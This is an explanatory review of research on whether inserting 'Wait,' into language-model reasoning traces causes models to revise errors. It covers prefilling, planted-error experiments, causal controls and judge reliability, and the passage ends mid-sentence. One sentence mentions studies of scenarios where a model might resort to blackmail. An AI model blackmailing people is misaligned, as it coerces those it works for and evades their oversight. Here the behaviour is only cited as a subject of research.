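# Whether cues such as "Wait," cause language models to reason more explicitly

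## What the cue is and what it would mean for it to cause reasoning

A large language model is a program that continues text. Many current models write out their working before they answer a question, and researchers call this working a chain of thought, or trace. Traces often contain the word "Wait," followed by a second look at an earlier step. Since 2025, researchers have also inserted the word into traces to test whether it makes a model correct mistakes it would otherwise have carried into its answer. A word or phrase that an experimenter inserts this way is called a cue, and the same word or phrase is called a marker when the model writes it on its own.

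"Wait," might influence the text that follows it, or it might only appear where the model was already going to correct itself. A person who mutters "hang on" before correcting a sum has usually noticed the mistake already, so the muttering doesn't cause the correction. In a language model, the word itself could have an effect, because the model uses each word it writes to compute the next.

### One token at a time

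Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token from that distribution and adds it to the text, and the model computes the next distribution from the longer text. For a question q, a trace so far t and a cue c, the probability of a continuation y with tokens y₁ to yₙ is therefore

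p(y | q, t, c) = p(y₁ | q, t, c) × p(y₂ | q, t, c, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | q, t, c, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A language model conditions each token on the text before it, including any cue such as "Wait,". The cue changes the probabilities for the next token, and it affects later tokens both directly and through the earlier tokens it made more likely.

Nothing in the formula records who wrote t or c, and this is what makes the experiments possible. In prefilling, an experimenter supplies the first part of a response and lets the model continue from there. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, describe what this does by splitting one probability into two. If x is the prompt, c the opening of the response and y the rest, then

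p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) × p(y | x, c)

The factor p(c | x) is the probability that the model writes the opening by itself, and p(y | x, c) is the distribution of what comes after it. Prefilling fixes c, so the model samples only the continuation, and its weights stay the same. A model that hardly ever writes "Wait," by itself may still continue very differently when the word is prefilled.

### From "step by step" to "Wait"

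Short phrases were known to have large effects on language models before researchers took an interest in "Wait." Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, began a model's answers with "Let's think step by step." Accuracy on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. They also tried phrases unrelated to reasoning, including "Abrakadabra!" and a remark about a good restaurant nearby. Accuracy with those was between 13.1% and 17.5%, no better than adding nothing. So the gain depended on which phrase was added, not just on adding text.

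The word "wait" became famous through *DeepSeek-R1*, a report that the Chinese company DeepSeek first published in January 2025. DeepSeek started with a base model, which is trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions or reason at length. It then applied reinforcement learning directly, a recipe called zero-RL, rewarding correct final answers and the required layout without constraining the content of the reasoning. This produced a reasoning model, meaning one trained further to write long traces before answering. Partway through training, the model interrupted its work on an algebra problem to write, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

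DeepSeek presented the passage as a sign that the model had learned to rethink. The passage is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because it names no mistake, squares both sides of the same equation as the first attempt did, and stops before an answer. A later, expanded version of the report gives counts of "wait" across training. The word was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. But at step 8,200 DeepSeek also doubled the maximum response length, and the report attributes a jump in both length and accuracy to that change. The counts therefore can't separate the effect of the word from the effect of the longer limit. They also don't show that reinforcement learning created the habit, since Kou, Hou and colleagues found in *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) that the word usually comes from training data.

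Also in January 2025, researchers went from observing the word to inserting it. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) blocked a model's signal that its reasoning was over and added "Wait" in its place, a technique they named budget forcing. In their showcase example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and signals the end of its reasoning. After the added "Wait," it rereads the question, spells out the word and counts three. Its final response describes the first answer of two as incorrect and attributes the error to a hasty reading.

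### Naming an error, revising, being correct

In the raspberry example, the model outputs a statement that there was an error, its answer changes, and the new answer is right. Each of these can occur without the other two.

In an invented problem, a box holds 12 pens, and Ana buys 3 boxes and gives away 5 pens. The question is how many pens she has left, and the right answer is 31. Suppose the trace so far contains a mistake, "Ana buys 3 × 12 = 38 pens," and a model has to continue from there.

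| Continuation | Names an error | Revises | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait, 3 × 12 is 36, not 38. 36 − 5 = 31." | yes | yes | yes |
| "Three boxes hold 36 pens, and 36 − 5 = 31." | no | yes | yes |
| "Wait, that's wrong, 3 × 12 is 34. 34 − 5 = 29." | yes | yes | no |
| "Wait, 38 looks wrong. Anyway, 38 − 5 = 33." | yes | no | no |
| "Three boxes hold 34 pens, and 34 − 5 = 29." | no | yes | no |
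| "She gives away 5, so 38 − 5 = 31." | no | no | yes |
| "She gives away 5, so 38 − 5 = 33." | no | no | no |

Essential AI's *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) defines explicit reflection as text that recognizes and addresses an earlier mistake, whether or not the final answer is right. The continuation that replaces 38 with 36 and says so is explicit reflection, and so is the failed correction to 34. Implicit reflection does require a right final answer, which the model reaches after faulty reasoning without saying that anything was wrong, as when it uses 36 without comment.

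Explicit reflection is visible in the text, but Essential AI infers implicit reflection from the result. It counts every correct answer after a faulty trace as reflection, and labels it implicit if a classifier does not flag it as explicit. "Implicit reflection" is therefore best read as a correct answer with no detected acknowledgement of the error. In the pen problem, "38 − 5 = 31" would be labeled implicit reflection, although the answer is correct only because two errors cancelled out. The label also covers explicit reflection that the classifier misses, which was between 24% and 39% of explicit cases when checked against human labels on three tasks.

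The explicit reflection rate is the share of all problems on which the model's text admits and addresses an error. Explicit accuracy is the share of all problems on which the model does this and also answers correctly. Implicit accuracy is the share it answers correctly without admitting an error, and the two accuracies add up to overall accuracy. A cue can therefore raise the explicit reflection rate without changing overall accuracy. The new admissions might come with wrong answers, or they might come on problems the model was already solving without admitting an error, in which case explicit accuracy rises and implicit accuracy falls by the same amount.

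Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) found something close to the second case in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*: an instruction to look for errors changed how a model wrote about them but did little for its answers. They changed a number in a correct trace and let the model continue. They then sorted the successful recoveries by hand into "faithful" ones, which identify the error, and "unfaithful" ones, which do not, an earlier form of the explicit/implicit distinction. In one condition, they prompted the model to be careful to notice and fix any mistakes. For Meta's Llama-3, the total number of recoveries did not detectably change, but more of them were faithful and fewer were unfaithful.

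There are other cases in which one outcome occurs without another. On one coding task in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, models began to point out their own errors earlier in training than they began to fix them. Kojima and colleagues saw models reach the right answer, go on writing unnecessary steps, and end up wrong. In *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), models often switched back and forth between answers after an added "Wait," with no consistent gain in accuracy. A study that reports only one of the three outcomes is therefore weak evidence about the other two.

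### What counts as an effect

Comparing traces that contain "Wait" with traces that do not is an easy way to study the word, but it can be badly misleading if the model writes "Wait" more often after errors that are easier to fix. In an invented example, a model continues two faulty traces, one with a glaring error and one with a subtle error. After the glaring error, it writes "Wait" 80% of the time and corrects the error 60% of the time, whether or not it writes "Wait". After the subtle error, both rates are 10%, and the correction rate is again the same with or without the word. If a researcher samples both traces equally often, 54% of the continuations with "Wait" fix the error, compared with 19% of those without it, even though the word has no effect on correction.

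An experiment removes this problem because the experimenter, and not the model, decides where the word goes. The causal effect of a cue is the difference

P(outcome | do(cue)) − P(outcome | do(control))

where "do" is notation from the theory of causal inference and means that someone set the condition, as opposed to finding it. Both terms refer to continuations of the same questions and the same partial traces. In practice a researcher samples continuations under each condition, counts how often the outcome occurs, and averages over many traces. Kou and colleagues use this definition with revision as the outcome. Replacing revision with an admission of error or a correct answer gives a different effect, possibly with a different sign.

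Unlike a person, a language model computes the same probabilities for what comes next whether it wrote "Wait," itself or an experimenter inserted it, provided the tokens up to and including the cue are identical. Observational counts are therefore distorted only by which texts enter the average. They give more weight to texts where the model is likely to write the cue, while an experiment gives each text the same weight with the cue and without it.

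Sometimes a cue that is associated with correct answers also raises accuracy when it is inserted. Wang and colleagues found that when the base model Olmo-3-7B answered competition problems from MATH-500, 50% of its correct answers opened with a period and two line breaks, compared with 14% of its incorrect ones. The model could easily have just used this opening more often on easier problems. But when they prefilled it on every problem, accuracy was about 75%, compared with 42% when the model chose its own opening.

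A weakness of insertion is that the experimenter may put words where the model would never have written them. *Thought Branches* (2025) compares two ways of adding a sentence with a given meaning to a trace, in scenarios where a model might resort to blackmail or whistleblowing. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from another context had effects near zero, while sentences with the same meaning that the model itself produced at that point, through repeated sampling, changed the outcome more. Inserting "Wait," could likewise have no effect because the word doesn't fit where it was inserted. I expect this to matter less for reasoning models, which write the word often, than for base models that almost never do.

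### What to compare the cue with

The size and meaning of an effect both depend on the control. The simplest control is to insert nothing and let the model continue from the same text. This comparison measures the total effect of the insertion, but it can't separate the effect of "Wait" from that of interruptions in general, since any interruption might disturb a model a little. When the model is about to stop, adding "Wait" also forces it to keep writing. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore included a condition in which they blocked the stop signal and added no word.

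Isolating the effect of the cue's meaning requires a neutral filler, a word that interrupts the text equally but carries no hint of error. Kou and colleagues chose "Next," for this purpose. They rejected "Hmm," which often introduces reflection itself, and "Okay," which is already known as an opening that can set off reasoning. "Next," is not perfectly neutral either, since it announces a further step and might discourage looking back. Comparing it with a condition where nothing is inserted shows whether it does.

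An open admission such as "Wait, I made a mistake" states what "Wait," at most hints at, so accuracy after the admission is a rough ceiling for accuracy after the bare cue rather than a baseline. If accuracy is much higher after the admission, the model could have repaired many of its errors but did not treat the bare cue as a sign of one. The admission can't be used to measure how often a model points out errors, because the experimenter has already pointed one out. Essential AI tested the admission, "Wait," and no cue on models at many stages of training.

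All of these controls vary the inserted words. Swapping the faulty trace for a correct one varies what the words refer to, and it guards against a flattering mistake. Suppose a cue makes a model revise 30% more often after a faulty step. That looks like error detection until it turns out that the same cue makes the model revise 30% more often after a correct step, in which case the cue has produced indiscriminate doubt. The quantity of interest is then a difference between two effects:

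[P(revise | faulty, cue) − P(revise | faulty, control)] − [P(revise | correct, cue) − P(revise | correct, control)]

If this is near zero, the cue prompts revision without making it any more selective.

### More than one route to a better answer

Even a clear effect on accuracy would not show how the cue produced it. The cue might lead the model to state that a step is wrong, and the model might then repair the step because of that statement. The cue might also work without the model admitting an error. Longer text is the obvious alternative explanation, since every extra token adds computation and gives the model more written working to build on. A second attempt will also sometimes succeed by luck where the first one failed, so a cue that merely restarts the solution would lead to some correct answers this way.

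Longer responses do not always score higher, though. Wang and colleagues found that some openings produced responses about twice as long as their best cue did, but scored lower than no cue. When they cut responses off at equal lengths, their cue still beat no cue from 1,000 tokens upward. *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports that adding "Wait" made a small model write more but did not restore the usual gains from longer reasoning. The model had been through reinforcement learning with a cap of about 4,000 tokens.

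These results rule out the simplest version of the length explanation, but they do not establish that the cue works through explicit reflection. Suppose that, after "Wait," the continuations that admit an error are right more often than those that do not. That comparison could reflect selection bias even though the experimenter assigned the cue, because the model's sampling determined which continuations contain an admission. Admissions may be more common where the error is easy to see and fix.

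## Planted errors with and without "Wait,"

DeepSeek had presented rethinking as a habit that its model picked up during reinforcement learning. In April 2025, Essential AI disputed this in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, after looking for the same behavior in base models, before any reinforcement learning. Models rarely correct themselves on ordinary benchmark questions, and each model makes different mistakes, so the researchers gave the models reasoning traces that already contained a mistake, added "Wait," at the end, and counted how often the models still reached the right answer.

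In one problem, a man buys a $400 radiator at 80% off and pays a mechanic for three hours at $50 an hour. The faulty trace correctly gives $80 for the radiator and $150 for the labor, but then gives the total as $80. After the inserted "Wait," a 7-billion-parameter model still early in its training continued, "80 is not the answer. What did I do wrong?" It then added the labor and gave the correct answer, $230.

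### How the errors get into the traces

GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems with worked solutions. To plant errors in the solutions, Essential AI had DeepSeek-V3, a large general-purpose model, turn each one into a short Python program and put a mistake into the program. Essential AI then converted the altered program back into prose. Of the seven kinds of mistake, one multiplies a starting quantity by a random factor. The other six change an operation, add a needless step or leave out a necessary one, either in the middle of the solution or at its end. Applying all seven to 1,319 problems produced 9,233 faulty solutions, and Essential AI dropped 163 of them because the final answer had not changed.

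The study also tests models on their own mistakes. Essential AI ran checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, on the original questions. It kept only the questions that every checkpoint of a given size got wrong, and used each checkpoint's wrong output as the faulty text.

| Dataset | Task | Source of the planted error | Planted cases | Own-error questions (7B, 13B, 32B models) |
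|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Math word problems | DeepSeek-V3 alters the worked solution | 9,070 | 140, 129, 68 |
| GSM8K-Platinum | The same, with faulty questions cleaned up | DeepSeek-V3 alters the worked solution | 8,223 | 113, 106, 50 |
| CruxEval-I | Find an input that gives a stated output | GPT-4o argues for a wrong answer | 605 | 276, 260, 181 |
| CruxEval-O | Predict a program's output | GPT-4o argues for a wrong answer | 704 | 310, 313, 243 |
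| BIG-Bench Hard | 27 kinds of reasoning puzzle | DeepSeek-V3's real mistakes, or arguments for a wrong answer | 6,511 | 712, 988, 588 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | A similar but unhelpful passage, with a wrong answer | 2,961 | 41, 83, 51 |

Each TriviaQA case gives a model a passage that resembles the relevant one, followed by the answer to a different question. The case contains no faulty reasoning, and the model succeeds if it recalls the right fact anyway.

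Quality control also differed between datasets. For the two coding tasks, Essential AI ran the code to confirm that each planted answer was wrong, and removed traces that contained the right answer or an admission of error. Some of the BIG-Bench Hard traces still contain such admissions. In one published example, the planted trace reaches a count of nine objects, continues with "Wait, I forgot to count the couch," and still gives nine as the answer. The model's correction after the inserted cue also begins "I forgot to count the couch." Another planted trace describes its own conclusion as a "misinterpretation." Traces like these already contain part of the self-correction that the study attributes to the cue.

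### Forty checkpoints and a classifier

The main models tested were 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Nineteen have 7 billion parameters, ten have 13 billion and eleven have 32 billion. Their training ranged from 38 billion to about 6 trillion tokens. Essential AI estimates each checkpoint's training computation as 6nt, where n is the number of parameters and t the number of training tokens. By this measure, the largest checkpoint took about 700 times as much computation as the smallest.

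Each checkpoint gets the four scores introduced earlier: overall accuracy, the explicit reflection rate, explicit accuracy and implicit accuracy. Software grades the answers, and it sometimes gives credit for flawed reasoning. On one problem about mixing drinks, a model had reached 14.67 liters of water through faulty reasoning. After "Wait," it noted that this was not a whole number and rounded up to 15. The right answer is 15, so the response counts as a successful explicit reflection, although the model never found the mistake.

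To detect explicit reflection, Essential AI prompted DeepSeek-V3 with a description of what to look for and two to four examples. Twenty-four people also labeled 360 outputs, with two people labeling each output and a review settling disagreements. Measured against these labels, the detector's precision (the share of flagged outputs that were correct) was 0.95 on GSM8K, 0.98 on CruxEval-O and 1.00 on TriviaQA. Its recall (the share of true cases it found) was lower, at 0.71, 0.76 and 0.61, so the reported rates of explicit reflection are probably too low.

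Essential AI does not print the classifier's prompt, so it is unclear whether the classifier's input included the inserted "Wait," as part of the model's output. The list of sample reflection phrases includes the word, but the full examples start the model's response after it. If the input did include it, the experimenters' own word may have counted toward an admission of error. The classifier's high precision suggests this was rare, unless the human labelers saw the word too.

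A model can also admit to the wrong mistake. One planted trace counts three cabbages as one, giving a total of 10 vegetables instead of 12. After the cue, a 32-billion-parameter checkpoint wrote, "I forgot the onion! That makes 11 vegetables." The trace had included the onion. This still qualifies as explicit reflection, although both the diagnosis and the new answer are wrong.

### Planted errors: more training, more admissions

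With "Wait," every checkpoint solved at least one planted case on five of the six datasets, and 31 of the 40 did so on CruxEval-I. Essential AI counts this as reflection in 231 of 240 combinations of dataset and checkpoint. This criterion is very easy to meet, because a single right answer among thousands is enough and some of the BIG-Bench Hard puzzles have only two options.

On planted errors, accuracy rises with the logarithm of training computation (correlations of 0.70 to 0.84), and so does the explicit reflection rate (0.49 to 0.85). On GSM8K, nearly all of the growth is in explicit accuracy, which has a correlation of 0.86 with computation, compared with 0.01 for implicit accuracy. TriviaQA is the exception because implicit accuracy also rises, with a correlation of 0.62, which makes sense for a task that mostly measures whether the model knows the fact.

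In another family, Qwen2.5, larger models also solved more planted cases, across six models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In a further test, Essential AI inserted "Wait," twice and found that 32-billion-parameter checkpoints with more training needed fewer words to solve a given number of problems.

I don't think we can learn much about the cue from these trends, since every run contained it. They show that as training goes on, models given a faulty trace plus "Wait," admit errors more often and give more right answers. But a model that has read more text is also better at arithmetic and at following a program, which alone would raise its accuracy on faulty traces.

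### The model's own errors

When the faulty text was the model's own, models succeeded at least once in 154 of the 240 combinations of dataset and checkpoint. One success was enough for a combination to count, so Essential AI's description of this as about 64.2% of "task attempts" could give the false impression that models corrected most of their mistakes.

The two columns for accuracy and the two for explicit reflection differ in a way that is easy to miss if one looks only at the successes:

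| Dataset | Accuracy, planted errors | Accuracy, own errors | Explicit reflection rate, planted errors | Explicit reflection rate, own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| CruxEval-I | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| CruxEval-O | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| GSM8K | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K-Platinum | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
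| Mean | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

*Correlation of each score with the logarithm of training computation.*

For explicit reflection, the average correlation is about the same whether the error is planted or the model's own. For accuracy it falls by half. So with more training, models object to their own wrong answers more and more often, but this does much less for their accuracy. (A correlation measures how steady a trend is, not how steep, so the table doesn't show how large either change was.)

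Part of the gap comes from how Essential AI chose the questions. A question enters the own-error set only if every checkpoint of that size failed it, so these questions are unusually hard. The planted-error set covers questions of all difficulties, many of which the model could have solved unaided. The two sets therefore differ both in who made the mistake and in how hard the question is. Separating these effects would require showing the model the same mistake on the same question, once as its own work and once as someone else's.

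### No cue, "Wait," and an open admission

A faulty trace makes the wrong answer more likely even before the model writes anything. Essential AI appended the right and wrong final answers to the same faulty trace and compared their perplexity, which is low for text to which the model assigns high probability. On GSM8K-Platinum, the wrong answer had the lower perplexity. The gap shrank over training and came close to zero for some of the 32-billion-parameter checkpoints, but it never reversed.

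The study's most important experiment for the present question asks whether a cue can counteract this. On GSM8K-Platinum, Essential AI gave models the same faulty traces with three different endings:

- condition A, with nothing added
- the usual "Wait,"
- condition B, with "Wait, I made a mistake"

Accuracy was lowest in A, higher with "Wait," and highest in B. Even in A, accuracy rose over training. Essential AI describes the gain from "Wait," as significant but gives no exact figure, because it published the results as curves without printed values.

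Only the ending differs, so this comparison supports a causal claim about accuracy. It does not establish that "Wait," makes models name errors more often, because Essential AI reports an explicit reflection rate for the "Wait," runs but not for condition A. It describes the models in A only as reflecting implicitly. Yee and colleagues found many openly acknowledged corrections in GPT-4 with no cue after the error, so the rate without a cue is not always near zero. However, GPT-4, unlike the OLMo-2 checkpoints, had been trained to follow instructions.

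The experiment also does not show why "Wait," helps. Essential AI did not test a neutral filler, as Kou and colleagues later did with "Next,". That comparison matters more than usual here because many of the faulty traces already end in a final answer. With nothing added, a model may stop there without correcting the error. Almost any word that kept it writing would then give it another chance to do so.

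Essential AI also did not insert the cue after correct traces, which would have shown whether it prompts indiscriminate doubt. Some of the published objections look indiscriminate, because a model could raise similar ones against a correct answer. In one, the model begins by objecting that 42.6 is not a whole number, and in another, that 120 is not a multiple of 100.

### The formula and where it comes from

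Essential AI goes further and proposes that the accuracy with "Wait," is a mixture of the other two conditions:

acc_Wait = e_Wait × acc_B + (1 − e_Wait) × i_acc_A

Here e_Wait is the explicit reflection rate after "Wait,", acc_B is the accuracy after the open admission, and i_acc_A is the implicit accuracy with no cue.

The formula follows from an identity plus two assumptions. After "Wait," each continuation either admits an error or doesn't, so overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracy in the two groups:

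acc_Wait = e_Wait × P(correct | admission, "Wait,") + (1 − e_Wait) × P(correct | no admission, "Wait,")

This is true by definition. The first assumption is that continuations with an admission are right as often as those in condition B, so acc_B replaces the first probability. The second is that continuations without an admission are right as often as those with no cue, so i_acc_A replaces the second.

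To take invented numbers, suppose that a model admits an error in 60% of its continuations after "Wait,", that accuracy after the open admission is 70%, and that implicit accuracy with no cue is 20%. Then

acc_Wait = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.42 + 0.08 = 0.50

If the model never admits an error without a cue, i_acc_A is the accuracy in condition A, and "Wait," has raised accuracy from 20% to 50%. If it sometimes does, implicit accuracy differs from the value the formula needs, because implicit accuracy is a share of all problems and the formula needs a share of the problems without an admission. The study doesn't report how often the model admits errors in condition A.

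The classifier's recall causes more trouble. Suppose the 60% in the example is the share that the classifier flags, and that its precision and recall on GSM8K carry over. The true share of admissions would then be 0.6 × 0.95 / 0.71, or about 80%. The classifier would have missed 23 admissions in every 100 continuations, which is more than half of the 40 it did not flag. If admissions raised accuracy to 70%, the unflagged group would be right at least 41% of the time, but the formula assigns it 20%. The discrepancy is small for checkpoints with few admissions and grows with the admission rate. A close fit at high rates would therefore be a little suspicious. It would mean that either the classifier did better on these runs than in its validation, or an admission makes less difference than the formula implies.

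### Does the admission cause the correction?

Essential AI concludes that the experiment "establishes the causal connection for explicit reflection through 'Wait,' in improving accuracy." There is strong evidence that "Wait," improves accuracy, but the claim that it does so through explicit reflection is subject to the selection bias described earlier, because the experimenters did not decide which continuations contained an admission.

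In another example with invented numbers, 60 of 100 faulty traces contain a glaring error and 40 a subtle one. After "Wait," the model reworks every problem from the start and gets 42 of the 60 and 8 of the 40 right. Its continuation contains an admission whenever the error is glaring and never when it is subtle, but the admission doesn't affect the reworking. Continuations with an admission are then right 70% of the time and those without one 20%, and overall accuracy is 50%. These numbers match those from the formula, even though admissions have no effect on accuracy here.

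The admission is a post-treatment variable, meaning the treatment itself can affect it. Splitting the "Wait," runs by whether they contain an admission undoes the balance the experiment created. Condition A contains all 100 traces, while the group with admissions contains only those where the cue led the model to remark on an error.

The kind of error can affect both how often a model recovers and how often it openly acknowledges the error. Yee and colleagues planted three kinds in GPT-4's traces: numbers miscopied from earlier text, fresh miscalculations, and miscalculations that the trace then repeated. GPT-4 recovered from and openly acknowledged the miscopied numbers most often and the repeated miscalculations least often. This pattern would mislead a comparison like Essential AI's, though the bias needn't always run in this direction. When Yee and colleagues made errors larger, by adding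 101 to a number instead of 1, all three of their models recovered more often. GPT-4 also named the error more often, but Claude 3 Opus named it slightly less often and made many more silent corrections.

Condition B gives Essential AI a reasonable reply. The experimenters supplied the admission on every trace and accuracy went up, so the text of an admission can improve answers, at least when someone else puts it there. The "Wait," runs with an admission did about as well as B. If the model's own admissions were concentrated on the easy errors and helped as much as supplied ones, those runs should have done better than B, which includes the hard errors too. We can't tell from the averages whether the concentration is weak, or whether the model's own admissions help less than supplied ones and the easier errors make up the difference.

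A better test would sample several hundred continuations of one faulty trace followed by "Wait," and compare those that open with an admission of error to those that open differently. The software draws each opening at random from the same distribution, so the comparison is as good as one with random assignment. This works only for admissions that come first, because one that follows the recalculation may be a result of it. Essential AI averaged three runs per experiment, far too few for this kind of comparison.

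### Similar tests on reasoning models

The closest follow-ups use reasoning models instead of base models, so they test whether the finding extends to other models rather than strictly replicating it. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted complete wrong traces, written by a small model, into the reasoning of larger models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Adding "But wait, let me think again" at the end raised accuracy a lot compared with the wrong trace alone, but the models remained far less accurate than when they solved the questions from scratch.

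The phrase is an explicit request for another attempt, so it is closer to an instruction than a bare "Wait," is. The same models were much worse at judging whether a wrong trace was correct than at solving the question themselves, so the phrase plausibly helps mostly by prompting a new solution, and less by helping the model find the mistake in the old one.

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted a single arithmetic error and compared runs with and without one added "Wait", which makes their test closer to Essential AI's in one respect. GPT-5 wrote the opening of a trace and stopped right after a mistake such as 3 + 4 = 6. Four models then finished the trace and wrote a final answer below it. Three of them, here called R1, are smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and the fourth is Qwen3-4B.

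Without the cue, the R1 models often carried the error through the whole trace to a wrong conclusion and then gave the right final answer without comment. This table gives the share of problems on which that happened:

| Model | GSM8K, no cue | GSM8K, "Wait" | MATH-500, no cue | MATH-500, "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 3.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| R1-8B | 55.1% | 21.8% | 41.0% | 48.8% |
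| R1-14B | 77.4% | 31.5% | 58.2% | 59.6% |
| R1-32B | 74.0% | 30.3% | 53.8% | 55.8% |

On GSM8K, the cue cut these late corrections by more than half. Phan and colleagues explain that the word lets the model fix the error in the trace itself. This is plausible, because without the cue the R1 models did so on fewer than 6% of GSM8K problems. The table alone isn't enough to confirm this, because a problem also leaves the category if the final answer becomes wrong. On the harder MATH-500 problems, late corrections became slightly more common with the cue.

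These categories also differ from Essential AI's because Phan and colleagues check whether the trace ends in the right answer, not whether it states that there was an error. They would count a trace that replaces 6 with 7 without comment as an explicit correction, while Essential AI would count it as implicit reflection. The reverse mismatch appears in one of their examples, about a woman who sells eggs. After "Wait," R1-32B wrote "that doesn't seem right," repeated the faulty sum and again concluded $20. Its final answer then used the correct sum and gave $18, with no mention of the change.

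Planted errors may make models look better at recovering from errors than they are. On unaltered GSM8K problems, R1-8B reached a wrong conclusion in its trace 17.5% of the time and still gave a correct final answer in only about one in nine of those cases. Its own errors presumably fall on problems it finds hard, as they did in Essential AI's study, so the comparison with planted errors isn't like-for-like.

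Memorization is another possible source of silent corrections. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a search for them in unaltered traces and reports only cases where the model had probably seen the test questions in training. A model that has memorized the answer can produce it without detecting the mistake. Phan and colleagues tested this explanation by having GPT-5 write new versions of the GSM8K problems with different numbers and settings. The R1 models still rescued 69% to 72% of them, so memorized answers can't account for most of their silent corrections. Essential AI reports no comparable check for OLMo-2, so some of what it counts as implicit reflection could be recall.

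## The cue after a correct step, compared with a neutral word

Inserting "Wait," after a correct step separates a model that checks its work from one that merely reacts to the word. A model that checks will find no error and continue, while one that treats the word as an instruction to revise may change a right answer to a wrong one. After a planted error, both models can write the same thing.

Kou and colleagues ran this test in October 2026, with the neutral filler that Essential AI's experiment lacked. Before the main run, they pre-registered their prediction that reinforcement learning turns "Wait," into an "operator," a word that makes a model revise whether or not anything is wrong. They also pre-registered the results that would refute it, including an effect of under 10 percentage points relative to the filler at the end of training, an effect less than 1.5 times the base model's,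 and synonyms that worked equally well at every checkpoint.

### Six ways to continue a correct step

The main test uses two series of checkpoints from OLMo-3, the successor to OLMo-2. The RL-Zero series applies zero-RL to the 7-billion-parameter base model. The Think series starts from a version already trained on reasoning traces and adds reinforcement learning. Kou and colleagues cut traces off after a step judged correct, at points where the model had originally continued without revising. They then inserted one of five openings, or nothing, and sampled four continuations for each of 300 partial traces.

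A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, judged whether the first three sentences of each continuation revised the step. The software removed the inserted word first, so the model did not see which word had been used.

| Series and checkpoint | Nothing | "Next," | "Okay," | "Hmm," | "Hold on," | "Wait," |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Zero, first (base model) | 3.8% | 5.0% | 4.4% | 8.8% | 13.3% | 11.7% |
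| RL-Zero, last | 6.7% | 5.5% | 5.4% | 13.2% | 21.3% | 20.8% |
| Think, first | 4.7% | 3.8% | 5.3% | 7.7% | 10.2% | 12.2% |
| Think, last | 5.1% | 6.0% | 4.7% | 8.9% | 11.8% | 15.1% |

*Share of continuations that the judge labeled as revising the correct step.*

"Next," works well as a neutral word because it does not seem to discourage looking back, which was a concern. The rate of looking back after it is within about a point of the rate with nothing inserted, sometimes above and sometimes below. "Okay," has no larger effect. Interrupting the text therefore has almost no effect on this measure, and the higher rates after the other three openings must come from something particular to them.

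At the last RL-Zero checkpoint, the effect of "Wait," relative to "Next," is

risk difference = 20.8% − 5.5% = 15.3 percentage points

risk ratio = 20.8 / 5.5 ≈ 3.8

The 95% interval for the difference is about 12 to 19 points. The difference was already 6.7 points in the base model, before any reinforcement learning. It more than doubled along RL-Zero but barely changed along Think, from 8.4 to 9.1 points. Taken at face value, the RL-Zero results exceed the thresholds for the size of the effect and its growth. But the cue doesn't force the model to revisit the step, since about four in five RL-Zero continuations after "Wait," left the correct step alone.

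### Is it the word or its meaning?

"Hold on," did slightly better than "Wait," at the first and last RL-Zero checkpoints, and "Hmm," did roughly two thirds as well. Kou and colleagues compare "Wait," with the average of the two synonyms, which it beats by 0.6 points at the start of RL-Zero and 3.6 at the end, but only because "Hmm," lowers that average.

The effect of "Hold on," also grew about as much during training as the effect of "Wait,". This is some evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning gave one particular word a special effect. A simpler explanation is that the trained model responds more strongly to any phrase that suggests a problem. In the Think series, "Wait," has a larger effect than both synonyms, by 2 to 6 points, so the exact wording may matter somewhat there.

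Inserting "Wait," had its largest effect in the base model Qwen2.5-32B, where it raised the judged revision rate by 36.2 points relative to "Next,". Kou and colleagues had found no "wait" in 424,454 tokens sampled from this model under one prompt format. A model can evidently respond to a cue it would not write, so this result doesn't support the concern that "Wait," might do nothing where it doesn't belong. But an out-of-place word might disrupt the model's reasoning, and the judge might label the resulting confused text a revision.

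### How good was the judge?

Kou and colleagues nevertheless call the whole test inconclusive, because they checked the judge and it did badly. A panel of ten people with PhD-level training read 40 of the continuations without seeing the judge's labels and agreed on a label for each. Three numbers describe how the judge compared:

- Cohen's kappa was 0.3. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Two raters who agree on 65% of items, where chance alone would give 50%, have a kappa of 0.3. Perfect agreement gives 1.
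- Sensitivity, another name for recall, was 26.8%, so the judge missed almost three in four revisions.
- Specificity was 93.9%. This is the share of non-revisions that it correctly leaves unflagged.

The kappa was below the minimum that Kou and colleagues had set before the audit. Kappa can understate the judge's reliability when an outcome is rare, but revisions were common in this sample, and a statistic less affected by rarity was 0.34.

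If the error rates were well known, one could correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard formula, in which p is the share of items that the judge flags:

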